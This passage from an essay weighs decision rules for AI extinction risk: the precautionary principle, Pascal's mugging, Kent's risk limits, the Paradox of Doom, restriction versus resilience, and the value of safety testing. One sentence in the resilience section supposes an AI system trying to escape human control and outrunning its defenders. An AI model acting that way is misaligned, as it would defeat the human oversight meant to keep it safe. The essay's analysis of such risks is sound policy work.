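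Restraint can also have a disastrous worst case. A country that holds back might lack the AI it needs to stop a pandemic, or a less careful rival might build the dangerous system first. As Sunstein wrote in *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), anyone who took precautions against every risk would have to reject every step, including doing nothing. If restraint and proceeding could both end in the same catastrophe, people can't use the worst-case rule to choose between them and have to ask which is more likely to cause it.

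### Pascal's mugging

The figure of 1,000 units for a catastrophe was arbitrary. Someone who counts everybody who might live over the next billion years could put the loss at a billion units instead. Even if restraint means giving up 500 units, the threshold then falls from 62.5% to about 1 in 1.6 million. A person who assumes a large enough loss can push the threshold below any probability that anyone could rule out.

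Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. The victim gives this a one-in-a-trillion chance, but that still amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so the victim apparently ought to pay. If the victim refuses, the stranger can threaten more people.

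People have proposed several ways out:

- They could ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate dangers of 1 in 2 million each add up to about 1 in 2,000, and someone who ignored each of them would ignore the total.
- They could cap the loss. With a cap of 10,000 units, the threshold for restraint that costs 500 is 6.25%. Above the cap, however, further deaths would count for nothing.
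- They could lower the probability as the threat grows, since anyone can name a larger number. This works well against a lying stranger, but less well when the large number comes from an estimate of how many people could live in future.
- They could require some evidence that the threat is real. Gardiner limits his principle to credible threats in this way, though people then have to agree on what is credible.

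Narayanan and Kapoor think that reasoning like Pascal's strongly influences people who work on AI safety. That criticism is fair to make of someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-billion chance and still makes it the world's top priority because of trillions of future lives. It doesn't fit Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%. A simple check is to leave out future generations and see whether the recommendation changes. A 3% chance of eight billion deaths is 240 million expected deaths, so someone who accepts the 3% doesn't need to count future generations to justify a cheap precaution. Critics would have to dispute either the 3% or whether the precaution works.

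### How small must an extinction risk be?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) based a limit on extinction risk on the rules that governments already apply to ordinary dangers. British policy on nuclear waste didn't accept a risk above one in a million per year of an event that would kill about five people, which amounts to five millionths of an expected death per year. With six billion people then alive, the same standard allows an extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then included future generations, supposing that Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years and that each would live for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

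Kent was responding to physicists who defended the American collider of 2000 with a bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe over its ten-year life. Multiplying that bound by the world's population gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad. The leader of CERN's safety panel called this multiplication "absurd".

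Others proposed an "asteroid test", which would accept any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy if it argued that far more die of natural causes.

No one could show that AI meets Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.005% a year, or 50 billion times the limit. But holding AI back probably couldn't meet the limit either, because that decision might change the risk of nuclear war by more than 10⁻¹⁵. If the limit rules out every option, it can't help anyone choose between them. Kent accepts that some risks may be worth taking for their benefits, but insists that this doesn't make them negligible. His most useful advice is that society should agree on acceptable limits before a project begins, and that experts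 with no stake in the project should take part in the debate.

The benefits of AI might also be counted in lives. If superintelligence would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that now occur each day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. On this crude count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 15 months. Bostrom (2003) also counted future people, and calculated that the same reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His paper comparing AI to surgery leaves future people out and mostly favours speed. This shocked Häggström, who had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing such risks. But the two papers are compatible, because Bostrom was answering different questions, one about everyone who might ever live and the other about people alive today.

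### The Paradox of Doom

Even if people agreed that the risk was too high, they might not want to pay to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model people who discount the future only because nobody may be there to enjoy it. In the model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying, and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies a benefit t years away by

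(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

Suppose M is the annual probability of extinction. Someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family of constant size, multiplies the value of a benefit t years away only by (1 − M)^t. They don't discount it further for individual deaths, because new family members replace those who die, but extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. If people think M is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. If they raise M to 1%, it keeps only 61%, and they become less willing to invest in the future, including in projects that would make extinction less likely.

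Growiec and Prettner make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will lower the risk, and this exception may cover most of the cases that matter. In the model, if the yearly risk of extinction is M, humanity can expect to survive another 1/M years, or 100 years at 1% and 20 years at 5%. Permanently lowering the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 11 years at 1% but less than half a year at 5%, so people who think the risk is higher gain less from a small improvement. But a measure that cut the yearly risk to 0.1% would add 900 years at 1% and 980 years at 5%, so people who fear extinction more would have slightly more reason to pay for it.

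Growiec and Prettner derived the paradox from a model and didn't test it on real people. After the Anthropic researchers' warnings in September 2026, some politicians called for a treaty or a ban, which would be surprising if fear of extinction simply made people give up on the future. Still, the model gives campaigners a good reason to explain what would reduce the danger as well as how large it is.

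### Restriction or resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions based on risk estimates that nobody can justify. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to defend its measures to those they burden, such as companies that build on AI models anyone can download. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

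In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare restricting AI with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments limited nuclear weapons with inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect restrictions on AI to delay its spread by a few months at most, and governments to keep tightening them as they fail. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks wherever they come from. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, and experts would use AI to find security flaws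 in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work.

Those who want to act sooner can reply that resilience mainly protects against misuse. Well-defended computers would also hinder an AI system that tried to escape human control, but perhaps not one far more capable than its defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence may come too late. They hold that a policy should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but by the same reasoning it should also be adequate if the risk is high, and they don't apply that test.

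Part of the dispute is about how much harm restraint would do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In terms of the example, they think the loss from restraint is far greater than 5 if AI is benign. They also doubt that restraint would prevent four out of five catastrophes. Either belief raises the probability of catastrophe needed to justify restraint, so someone with a fairly high P(doom) could still agree with them about policy.

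A government could defend a restriction without an agreed probability of catastrophe by publishing its estimates of the costs and the threshold probability they imply. It would then only have to show that the risk is probably above that threshold. If the threshold were 0.625%, anyone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would still oppose the restriction.

### Waiting and reversible steps

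Opponents of restrictions can argue that governments should wait before they regulate, and supporters can argue that companies should wait before they build. Sunstein quotes official American guidance, in force until 2023, that told agencies to consider deferring a decision while they gathered data, but also warned that delay has costs. He notes that an agency that lacks the information to decide will usually also lack the information to calculate those costs.

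When people do have rough numbers, they can calculate whether a safety test is worth waiting for. Suppose a government puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 25%. Restraint would mean a loss of 500 units if AI is safe and 700 if it is dangerous, while proceeding would mean no loss if AI is safe and 1,000 if it is dangerous. Proceeding at once therefore has an expected loss of 250. With a perfect test, the government would choose restraint only if AI was dangerous, and the expected loss would fall to 0.25 × 700, or 175. The test would be worth waiting for if the delay caused a loss of up to 75 units. For a test that caught 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly failed 10% of safe ones, that limit would be only 22.5.

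The imperfect test is worth nothing to a government that puts the danger at 3%, because a failed test would raise its estimate only to about 20%, far below the 62.5% at which it would choose restraint. The test is also worthless to a government that starts at 3% but puts the loss from restraint at 5, because a pass would lower its estimate only to 0.68%, just above its 0.625% threshold for restraint. Before it pays for a test, a government should say which results would make it stop and which would make it proceed.

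Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a highly capable system, because they can then study it directly instead of guessing from weaker ones, so many of his models favour a short pause late in development over a long one early on. In his simpler models, a long wait is worthwhile only when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because developers soon have what they need if it advances quickly and gain little by waiting if it hardly advances at all. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

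If nobody knows how large the risk is, reversible steps have an advantage over irreversible ones. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that millions of people have downloaded. A government can pass a restriction that expires after two years unless legislators renew it. Other restrictions can be lifted later, as when courts and later administrations removed the limits that the US government placed on exporting encryption software in the 1990s. But a patient who dies while a restriction delays a treatment can't be brought back, and a government may be slow to give up powers it took for an emergency. Extinction is the only one of these losses from which nobody could recover, which is a good reason to give it extra but not unlimited weight.
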